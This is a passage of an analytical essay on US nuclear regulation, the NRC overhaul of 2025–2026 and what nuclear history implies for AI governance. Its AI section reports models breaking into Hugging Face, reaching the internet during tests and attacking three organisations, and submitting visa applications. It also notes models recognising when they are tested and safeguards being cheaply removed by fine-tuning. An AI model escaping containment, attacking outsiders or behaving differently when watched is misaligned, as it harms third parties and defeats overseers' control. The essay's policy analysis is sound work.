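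Delay is expensive. If a utility borrows at 8 percent and spends the money evenly over six years, interest adds about 28 percent to the cost, compared with about 68 percent if the same work takes twelve years.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) broke down American costs by component. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, and the paper linked roughly a third of the rise to safety requirements. It also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, and that workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. A third probably understates the full effect of regulation, since some of the supervisors were there to satisfy inspectors and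 some of the workers were waiting for approvals, but it is still far from Cohen's figure.

Regulation accounts for only part of the delays and high cost of the newest American reactors. Georgia Power and its partners finished two at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and for about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. Builders had started before the detailed design was complete, and factory-made modules arrived late or badly made. Safety rules also contributed, because the manufacturer had to redesign the outer building to withstand an airliner crash.

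France and South Korea built reactors more cheaply than the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in France than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. In both countries one state-owned utility repeatedly ordered the same few designs, whereas dozens of American utilities ordered plants of differing designs. This suggests that a country can regulate reactors and still build them affordably.

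The comparison has weaknesses. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study left out interest, which hides the cost of delay, and that the Korean figures came from the utility without an independent audit. South Korea shut reactors in 2013 after investigators found forged safety certificates for cables, so some of the saving may have come from weak oversight. France has also lost its advantage. Its latest reactor, at Flamanville, started up 12 years late at about four times the original budget.

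Even if reactors had been cheaper, they might not have displaced much coal in the United States in the 1980s, because electricity demand was growing far more slowly than utilities had forecast. Utilities cancelled coal plants too.

### Deaths after reactors closed

Researchers can more easily estimate the harm from closing a working reactor, because they can see what replaced it. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants over safety problems, under pressure from the NRC. Edson Severnini (2017) found that coal plants in the region replaced most of the lost power, and that birth weights seemed to fall in the counties where pollution rose most. This is one of the few cases where the harm follows fairly directly from safety regulation.

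The larger estimates come from Japan and Germany after the Fukushima accident.

| Study | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), Japan | Compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts, and counted extra deaths in cold weather | At least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities, 2011–2014 |
| Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), Germany | Used hourly data to model how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open | About 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution |
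| Kharecha and Sato (2019), both countries | Assumed that the two countries had cut coal instead of nuclear power | 28,000 deaths, 2011–2017 |

The Japanese cities held about 28 percent of the population, so the same rate nationwide would give about 4,600 deaths, or 1,100 a year. That can be set against the meltdowns the shutdown might have prevented. Suppose each of Japan's 50 remaining reactors had a 1 in 4,000 chance of melting each year, the world average so far. The chance of losing one was then about 1.25 percent a year, and a meltdown would have had to kill

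1,100 ÷ 0.0125 = 88,000 people

for the shutdown to break even on lives. Officials attribute roughly 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the strain of evacuation and its aftermath, and radiation has added few if any. Even if Japanese reactors were ten times as dangerous as the average, closing all of them for years probably cost more lives than it saved.

There are good objections to each of these numbers. The estimate of cold-weather deaths depends on people heating their homes less when prices rise, but some of the change may reflect a national campaign to save electricity. The German study holds the rest of the power system roughly constant, although the phase-out may have helped win support for wind and solar power. The 28,000 figure is the least useful for judging the actual decision, because neither government was choosing between closing a reactor and closing a coal plant.

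None of this shows that safety standards were too strict. The German government closed its reactors because voters wanted to give up nuclear power, and no upgrade would have kept them open. In Japan, the rules contributed to the shutdown, but so did lawsuits, local opposition and the years it took to set up a regulator that people trusted. If Japan had made its plants flood-proof before 2011, it would probably have avoided both the meltdowns and the shutdown.

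### The backfit test

Since the 1980s, the NRC has normally had to show that any change it wants to impose on an existing reactor, which it calls a backfit, would substantially increase safety and that this increase justifies the cost. The station blackout rule of 1988 passed this test easily.

The main exception is for changes needed for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum that the law demands. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the backfit rule because it could have let the NRC weigh costs even for those changes. Congress never defined adequate protection in numbers, so the commissioners decide what it covers, and their decision often determines whether a change is required. After Fukushima they used this exception to order portable pumps and generators without the usual cost test, but they did not apply it to filtered vents.

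### A $15 million filter

In 2012, the NRC considered whether 31 American boiling water reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima should have filtered vents, which were already used in Sweden and France. NRC staff estimated the cost at about $15 million per reactor and the chance of core damage at about 1 in 50,000 a year. At the time, the NRC valued each person-rem of radiation avoided at $2,000.

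Suppose, in round numbers, that a filter would prevent 400,000 person-rem of public radiation exposure and $1.5 billion in property contamination if an accident occurred. Suppose also that the reactor will run for another 25 years.

- Radiation avoided: 400,000 × $2,000 ÷ 50,000 = $16,000 a year
- Property saved: $1.5 billion ÷ 50,000 = $30,000 a year
- Total over 25 years: $46,000 × 25 = $1.15 million

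The filter would cost 13 times as much as it was worth. The NRC has since raised the value of a person-rem to more than $5,000, which would bring the benefit to only about $1.8 million. But the result depends heavily on the accident rate. The filter breaks even if core damage happens about once in 3,800 reactor-years, and reactors worldwide have so far had about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years.

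The staff's own calculation also found that the filters would cost more than they were worth, but the staff recommended them anyway. They argued that the estimates were too uncertain to rely on, that containment is the last barrier once the core has melted, and that operators would vent sooner if they knew the steam was fairly clean. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, preferred to set a performance target and let owners choose how to meet it.

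Most commissioners were unwilling to let unquantified benefits outweigh such a lopsided calculation. With enough such benefits, the staff could justify almost anything. In March 2013 the commissioners required stronger vents that would work during a meltdown, but without filters, and told the staff to keep studying the question. Owners argued that spraying water into the containment would trap many of the same particles for less money. In 2015 the commissioners dropped the idea of a filter rule.

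Their decision was defensible for an average American reactor, but it relied heavily on the 1 in 50,000 estimate. A filter is most useful in accidents that are missing from the risk model, and the cost test doesn't count that benefit.

### Rewriting the rules in 18 months

Congress and the White House have since pushed the NRC to give more weight to the benefits of nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties in 2024, directed the agency to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. On 23 May 2025 President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House, 2025). In it he accuses the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the pollution from other fuels, and orders staff cuts, a decision on any new reactor within 18 months, and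 a "wholesale revision" of the rules, to be final by 23 November 2026.

In March 2026 NRC officials still said they would meet that date (American Nuclear Society, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to run "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The expected dates below come from *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear think tank, updated on 1 September.

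| Subject | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Expiry dates for obsolete rules | Final, January 2026 |
| Fees, with caps on some charges | Final, June 2026 |
| Use of test results from Energy and War Department reactors | Final, October 2026 |
| Faster hearings when opponents contest a licence | Final, October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the outside safety committee | Issued in November, open to objections |
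| Microreactors | Proposed, final rule expected January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed, final rule expected February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed, final rule expected February 2027 |

The NRC mostly finished procedural rules on time and missed the deadline for the rules that matter most for safety. It is also narrowing the role of the committee that advised on filtered vents. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues.

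The new licensing framework, Part 53, came out in March 2026. Congress had asked for it before Trump's order. Older rules assume a water-cooled reactor, so a company with a gas-cooled or molten-salt design had to request many exemptions. Under Part 53, such a company can use a risk analysis to show which safety features its design needs. The NRC expects this to cut application costs by as much as half, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026).

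In the same month, the NRC changed how it inspects existing plants. It expects to spend 38 percent fewer hours on routine direct inspection and to report fewer problems of very low safety significance.

The expiry dates, or sunsets, come from a separate order of April 2025. The NRC concluded that it could not legally let most of its rules lapse, and chose mainly ones that nobody used. The exception was the requirement that designers of new reactors plan for the impact of a large airliner. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025), the NRC said it had never quantified this requirement's benefit and now judged that the benefit did not justify the cost. Nobody can put a reliable probability on such an attack, so this is the same problem as with the filters. The NRC also planned to give future rules conditional expiry dates no more than five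 years away.

### What happened to the radiation limits

The maximum doses have not changed, and the NRC's July 2026 proposal would keep them. It would drop the further duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits, as McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported. Facilities would instead have to take stronger precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. Nieh describes this as "removing the ambiguity". People near nuclear sites could still receive higher doses than they do now, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

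The duty rests on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that any dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The effects of very small doses are hard to measure, but a 2023 study of some 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose even at fairly low levels. The claim in Trump's order that the model lacks a sound scientific basis is therefore too strong.

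The model also affects the backfit test. The 400,000 person-rem in the filter example could be 2 million people receiving 0.2 rem each. At one death per 2,000 person-rem, that is 200 deaths. If doses below 1 rem did no harm, there would be no deaths to prevent, and the calculation would show no health benefit from the filter. Dropping the model could therefore make future safety measures much harder to justify, even if the dose limits stayed the same.

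### Is the overhaul a good idea?

Supporters have a strong case on licensing. NuScale, a company with a small reactor design, spent more than $500 million preparing it for approval. The NRC can also move faster than it used to. In its own review of the year after the order, the NRC (2026) reported that it had renewed one plant's licence in under 12 months and issued the first commercial construction permit for an advanced reactor in decades. It did both before most of the new rules existed, which suggests that deadlines and management were a large part of the problem.

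The order's historical argument is weaker. It blames the NRC because only two of the reactors the agency has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. But the NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and their owners finished two. Cheap gas and high construction costs were the main reasons the other 12 weren't finished.

Supporters of fewer inspections argue that plants perform far better than they did in the 1980s, so inspectors now spend many hours on trivial faults. Some of those hours are probably wasted. But plants may perform well partly because they are inspected, and Davis-Besse's performance indicators were good while its reactor lid was corroding.

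Critics also worry about the NRC's independence. The agency must now send its significant rules to the White House for review, which independent agencies historically did not have to do. NTI, the nuclear security non-profit, says the president's orders have "compromised the political independence" of the agency. Nieh rejects this and told Murphy that the NRC would not approve anything unsafe, however long the review took. The AEC's record is a reason to take the worry seriously, since it too had orders to get reactors built.

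### How anyone would know if risk had risen

Meltdowns are too rare to settle the argument soon. If the changes doubled the annual risk of core damage at each of 95 American reactors, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of ten years without core damage at any of them would fall only from about 95 to 91 percent.

Precursors would show a change much sooner. If the fleet normally has about ten a year, a doubling would stand out within a year or two, though a 30 percent rise might take four or five years to detect. Other useful figures are unplanned shutdowns, failures of backup pumps and generators in tests, the time taken to restore outside power, and radiation doses to workers and neighbours. Analysts would need these figures for each plant, for several years before and after the changes.

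The number of inspection findings will be a poor guide to plant safety, because the NRC has cut inspection hours and changed what counts as a reportable problem. Findings would fall even if the plants stayed the same. In September 2026 the NRC also proposed reducing the reporting of non-emergency events, according to *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026). Many precursors are non-emergency events, so the number recorded could fall for the same reason. Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which generally supports the proposal, has told the NRC it is concerned about losing some of the reports.

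The NRC could have cut inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants first and compared the two groups. It could still run a similar test by giving a sample of plants the old, longer inspections each year. If inspectors at those plants found serious problems that the shorter inspections missed, the 38 percent cut would have gone too far.

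## How much of the nuclear record applies to AI?

People who want tighter control of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from almost every part of this history. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). He has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Klyman and Piliero also quote Jason Matheny, a former US national security official, who wants to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that Americans would be glad to see their rivals use.

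### The literature and its critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works address how to govern a powerful technology in its first years, how rival states can manage the danger they pose to each other, which international institutions and agreements to build, and how to regulate safety at home.

Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but argues that comparing them is still useful. Nuclear strategists have a precise vocabulary for deterrence and stability. Failures such as the Baruch Plan show what to avoid, and bold proposals for AI are easier to raise because governments once seriously discussed such a plan. One of her better examples is a study by Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos. He concludes that an AI developer shouldn't leave safety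 work until the end in the hope of having a secure lead by then, because rivals would probably be close behind.

This defence works well for warnings but is weaker for institutions, because an AI inspectorate would have to work on AI as it actually is. Hatz's selection rules also favour her conclusion, because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI. An author who argued only that the comparison misleads people might therefore not be among the 43.

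*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes three main objections. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like a weapon. Second, it has no equivalent of enriched uranium that a few governments can keep from everyone else. Third, a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI's value rises gradually with its quality, so there is no clear line between having it and not having it. Klyman and Piliero add that software that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private companies also do most AI development, having built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

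Röhrlich has a good answer to the objection that AI has no built-in dividing line. Nuclear technology didn't come with one either, and most proliferation crises have been disputes about where to draw it. Diplomats negotiated the limits over decades and adopted the ones that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable. But they could write those limits in kilograms and percentages of uranium-235. Whether AI negotiators have anything as easy to measure depends on the rule, so it makes sense to consider the interventions one at a time.

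### Chips in place of uranium

The supply chain for specialised chips is the closest thing in AI to an enrichment plant. Companies train the most advanced AI models on thousands of these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the best ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) asks whether inspectors could use chips to check compliance with an AI treaty. In the scheme it considers, mechanisms built into the chips would record enough about a training run to show whether it followed the rules, and inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners had declared and had not been tampered with. One possible rule is that training must stop if the model becomes too good at hacking.

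Baker found that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failure. But there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and successful cheating might still be unknown. His more useful finding is that each of these systems grew out of a weaker one. IAEA inspectors, for example, went from checking research reactors to checking all of a country's declared facilities. He therefore recommends starting early with an incomplete verification system for AI, and developing inspection methods that don't expose company secrets.

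Chips are harder to control than uranium in several ways. They give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre is harder to detect. AI Frontiers mentions reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China. A finished model is a set of files, and once a company publishes them, nobody can take them back.

The amount needed can fall, too. A bomb maker needs roughly as much uranium now as 40 years ago, but AI researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it would be

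1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

of the original amount. A treaty limit that caught a dangerous model in its first year would then miss an equally dangerous one in its fourth. Chip controls could still delay a rival and reveal the largest projects, which is much of what export controls achieved against nuclear programmes, but the delay would probably be shorter.

Counting chips also can't show whether a model trained on them is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of INF treaty inspectors, who measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Experts on both sides could check the reading. No measurement of an AI model is yet accepted in that way.

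### Proof of safety before release

A company can't run a reactor until it has convinced the NRC that the reactor is safe enough. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the same burden on AI developers. A regulator would set a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe, and a developer would have to show that the risk from its work stayed below it. The paper gives 1 in 100,000 as an example for loss of control over an AI system and for AI-enabled biological weapons.

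They do not specify whether this limit applies to each year, each model or the whole industry. American warhead requirements had the same gap before the Walske criteria of 1968. If the limit applied to each model, and six companies each released four models a year, the total permitted risk would be 24 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,200.

The lack of evidence is a bigger problem. A reactor analyst can estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, because engineers have seen thousands of them fail. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can yet break a harmful action down into component failures with known rates.

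Wasil and colleagues propose three substitutes: how the model behaves in tests, what researchers can see of its internal workings, and how its developers built it. Tests are the most advanced of these, and they are easier to repeat on AI than on nuclear weapons. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A computer can run that many trials fairly cheaply, whereas Sandia could never have burned three million weapons. But a model may behave differently outside the test. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which makes a clean result much less convincing. Inspections at Peach Bottom had a similar weakness, because operators were unlikely to fall asleep in front of visiting inspectors.

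*Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting the largest AI projects until developers can prove the projects are safe, but it concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Three years later, Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for studying the inside of a model are still too immature to provide conclusive evidence.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses a compromise: using risk estimates to help choose limits on what a model can do, then testing for those abilities. The station blackout rule worked similarly. Owners had to show that they could cool a reactor for four or eight hours without power, which was much easier to check than a probability. But the NRC had risk studies to help it choose the number of hours.

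A regulator could license AI systems before a tested risk model exists. The AEC licensed reactors for two decades before Rasmussen's team produced the first full risk assessment. But early AI licences would then depend heavily on the regulator's judgement, and the AEC's judgement suffered because the agency was also supposed to get reactors built.

### Who would pay

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power is a better guide for AI than nuclear weapons are, since it involves private companies and accidents too large for them to pay for. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, works out a scheme for AI based on nuclear power. An AI developer would be liable for a catastrophe even if it had not been careless, and no other party would be liable. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. The scheme would also cover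 events that could easily have become catastrophes.

Trout's best argument is that insurance would counter optimism about risk. When several companies guess how dangerous a new model is, the one with the lowest guess will tend to move fastest and win the market. An insurance premium would make that company pay for the risk before anything went wrong. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because they would have to pool their money and so would gain little by undercutting one another.

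He calls the nuclear scheme a successful precedent, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. No American accident has tested the upper layers of coverage, since Three Mile Island cost the insurers only $71 million. INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom were also supposed to go to the owner's insurer, but the plant did not improve much. AI insurers would start with even less information about what they were covering. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. A meltdown happens at an identifiable plant, but after a cyberattack, the developer could blame the customer who removed the model's safeguards, and both could blame the victim's outdated software.

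Shared premiums might do more for AI than they did for reactors, because there are fewer leading companies. For $8 billion of damage, American reactor owners would each pay about $79 million per reactor. If six AI companies split the same bill, after the same $500 million of private insurance, each would owe

$7.5 billion ÷ 6 = $1.25 billion.

That would give each company a strong interest in how the other five behaved. Discounts for safer companies would strengthen it, if anyone could measure which companies were safer.

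### Reporting the near misses

The accident at Three Mile Island might not have happened if its operators had known about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring AI companies to report such warnings. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write down why it believed the model posed no threat to national security. Any event that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate and order every relevant company to make changes. This definition of an incident is better than one based on damage because it would include near misses.

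AI companies have already had such incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. It is preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But both cases exposed a gap in the law, because the Act exempts research and lawyers question whether it covers events that happened during tests. Ortega's proposal has a similar gap, since it applies only to models already released to the public.

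Nobody can score these events the way the NRC scores a precursor, because there is no risk model for them. Researchers can still track escapes per thousand tests over time, as long as the companies keep reporting them.

That is a lot to ask when the companies under investigation are the ones that disclosed what happened. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the White House's AI task force took its first action in October, after an Anthropic model in testing submitted visa applications. The task force has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Threats can produce reports, but they also give companies a reason to define incidents narrowly. *Beyond Training* (2026) prefers aviation's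 practice, where reporting is separate from liability and investigators are independent of both the airlines and the regulator.

### Safety methods for rivals

Ding found that the United States could share the idea of a coded lock with a rival much more easily than it could share a modern lock. RAND applies a similar distinction to China and suggests that incident reporting and risk management are safer subjects for cooperation than technical methods. A technique that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and possibly a better weapon, whereas a lock doesn't increase a bomb's yield.

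Nobody has invented a lock for AI comparable to those on nuclear weapons. The hardest job on Wiesner's 1962 list was to make a weapon useless to an organised group that had seized it. Anyone can download a model whose files are public, so it is in the same position as a seized weapon from the day of its release. Klyman and Piliero report that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

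Some people would rather limit behaviour, and suggest the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model. Governments might notify one another of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. The US and Soviet navies could see what each other's ships were doing, but a government that didn't report a training run might not be caught.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is a small step of this kind. The signers, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did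 not sign. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed on a binding duty to notify one another of nuclear accidents. They had the IAEA to draft the agreement, and the radioactive cloud gave them an urgent reason to reach one.

An IAEA for AI would take longer to create. Hatz lists the usual objections: the IAEA has trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to track than uranium, and governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is. Röhrlich warns against assuming that Hiroshima made governments agree about the danger of nuclear weapons. Creating the agency still took more than a decade after the bombing, and Eisenhower proposed it partly to promote nuclear technology and American leadership.

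### Auditors without a regulator behind them

INPO worked because a few companies ran similar reactors, an accident at one could close the rest, and the NRC could shut a plant that ignored INPO's inspectors. There are also only a few leading American AI companies. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House on dates for the safety promises they made in September (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

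| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | A group of its own staff who keep watch on how safe its models are |
| End of 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | A public timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum company standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | As a goal only, a session at which independent board members check whether the company is complying |

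The promises are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the five gives anyone the power to delay a release. INPO was right about Peach Bottom for more than two years before the NRC shut it down, so an accurate audit may change very little if nobody has to act on it. The board committee could be the most useful item on the list, because INPO made the most progress at Peach Bottom when it bypassed the executives and went to the board.

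AI companies' fates are less closely tied than the utilities' were. Most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another company run its reactor well. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and some of what they know about safety is a trade secret. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences to any company. The European Commission, by contrast, is looking at two AI companies over their own incidents, which gives the others some reason to be careful but also a chance to get ahead.

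### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Sandia engineers who campaigned for safer warheads worked for a laboratory that did not own the finished weapons. One of them, Peurifoy, could refuse to sign off a new weapon, but they still needed a senator's help. AI researchers who press for safety usually work for the company that wants to sell the product. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programmes were.

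On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

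Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the three researchers shared. The researchers may have broken a rule and also been doing something useful. Either way, METR lacks the power of a nuclear regulator. When managers at Peach Bottom didn't act on the General Electric engineers' complaint, the engineers took it to the NRC, which could order a shutdown within a week. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. The messages could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

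### One technology in one surviving world

Nuclear history contains hundreds of accidents and agreements, but most of them involved the same two superpowers and the same few designs, so they are a single case rather than independent evidence. Comparing AI to a different technology can also change the lesson. Governments largely failed to contain strong encryption software in the 1990s, which suggests that controlling AI models is hopeless. Airlines became very safe by investigating a long series of crashes, which suggests learning from failure, but that is a bad plan if the first failure could be enormous. Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 analogies for AI.

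One way to reduce this problem is to look for advice that several comparisons support. Incident reporting is fairly well supported, since the evidence for it comes from both aviation and nuclear power. The case for controlling a scarce material depends much more on the nuclear example.

The nuclear record is also subject to survivorship bias. In a hypothetical set of 100 worlds with nuclear weapons, 50 have good precautions and a 5 percent chance of a war that ends civilisation, and 50 have poor precautions and a 40 percent chance. About 78 worlds would survive, about 30 of them with poor precautions. Historians in all 78 would find that no such war had happened, and many would probably credit the precautions. This bias applies more to all-out war than to reactor accidents or a single accidental explosion, which would leave plenty of people to record them.

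Speed may be the most important difference. Fowler's letter about unsafe bombs took more than 15 years to produce a comparable order, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. Hatz suggests that which part of nuclear history is most relevant to AI may change faster than scholars can study it. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers far more quickly than the Air Force could refit a missile, but each new model is as untried as the reactor at Three Mile Island was.

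Reactor analysts could combine decades of records because pumps kept failing in much the same ways. Nobody yet knows whether one AI model's failures reliably predict the next model's. AI companies could start to find out by running the same tests on each new model and publishing how well the old results predicted the new ones.
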